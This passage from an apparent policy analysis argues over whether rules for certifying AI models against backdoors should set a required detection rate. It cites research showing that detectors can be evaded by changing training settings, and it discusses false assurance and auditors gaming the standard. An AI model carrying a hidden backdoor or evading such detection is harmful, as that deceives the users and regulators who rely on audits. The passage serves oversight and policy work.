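The 60-day period is a compromise. If every certificate ended on the day a method failed, a problem with the auditor's tool could force banks to switch off a model they depend on. Leaving the certificates in place until they expire would mean relying on a method the authority knows is too weak.

### Should there be a number at all?

Opponents of a numerical pass mark can cite Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Backdoors are especially hard to test for, since one detector's score fell from 100% to 0% when Yan and colleagues changed two training settings. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. Microsoft's scanner, published shortly after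 their report, suggests that this is too pessimistic for simple backdoors in models of moderate size.

False assurance could also leave users worse off than no audit would. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a bank's monitoring would stop nine in ten attacks. The chance of a backdoor that monitoring would fail to stop is 1 in 10,000. If the bank then buys a certified model and drops its monitoring, the chance of an unstopped backdoor rises to about 1 in 4,750, even if the certificate's detection rate is correct. California's legislators seem to have had a similar worry, because SB 813 requires the agency to state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI model.

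Setting a required detection rate also leads people to work toward that number. Auditors would spend their research budgets on the published backdoor families, and developers would stop improving once their models passed. Keeping families secret reduces the first problem but not the second.

The required detection rate might also be out of date before anyone used it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting too early on AI risks entrenching ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Illinois passed its audit requirement in July 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028. A detection rate written into that law would have been based on detectors about 18 months old by the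 time it applied.

But leaving out the number lets developers and the auditors they pay decide what is good enough. In an open letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argue that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards, and that audits should be mandatory and independent. The letter does not mention backdoors, but its argument applies to them, because if each auditor sets its own standard, developers have a reason to hire the most lenient one.

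False assurance is at least as likely when a rule sets no minimum detection rate. The optimisation search that Hughes and colleagues tested recovered none of the planted triggers. An auditor could use that search today, truthfully report finding no backdoor, and satisfy a rule that requires only an audit. The report would look the same as one from an auditor whose method finds 90% of planted triggers. Even a low pass mark would exclude the first auditor, and a published detection rate would let buyers tell the two apart.

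A pass mark seems much easier to defend for detection methods than as a safety score for a particular model, because a regulator can test methods repeatedly on models with known answers. Putting the pass mark in regulations instead of the statute would make it easier to revise. SB 53 already requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, and a similar review could update the pass mark and the backdoor families.

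A pass should not protect a developer from liability. SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. Under the same rule for backdoor certificates, a developer that passed the audit but ignored other evidence of tampering could still be held liable.
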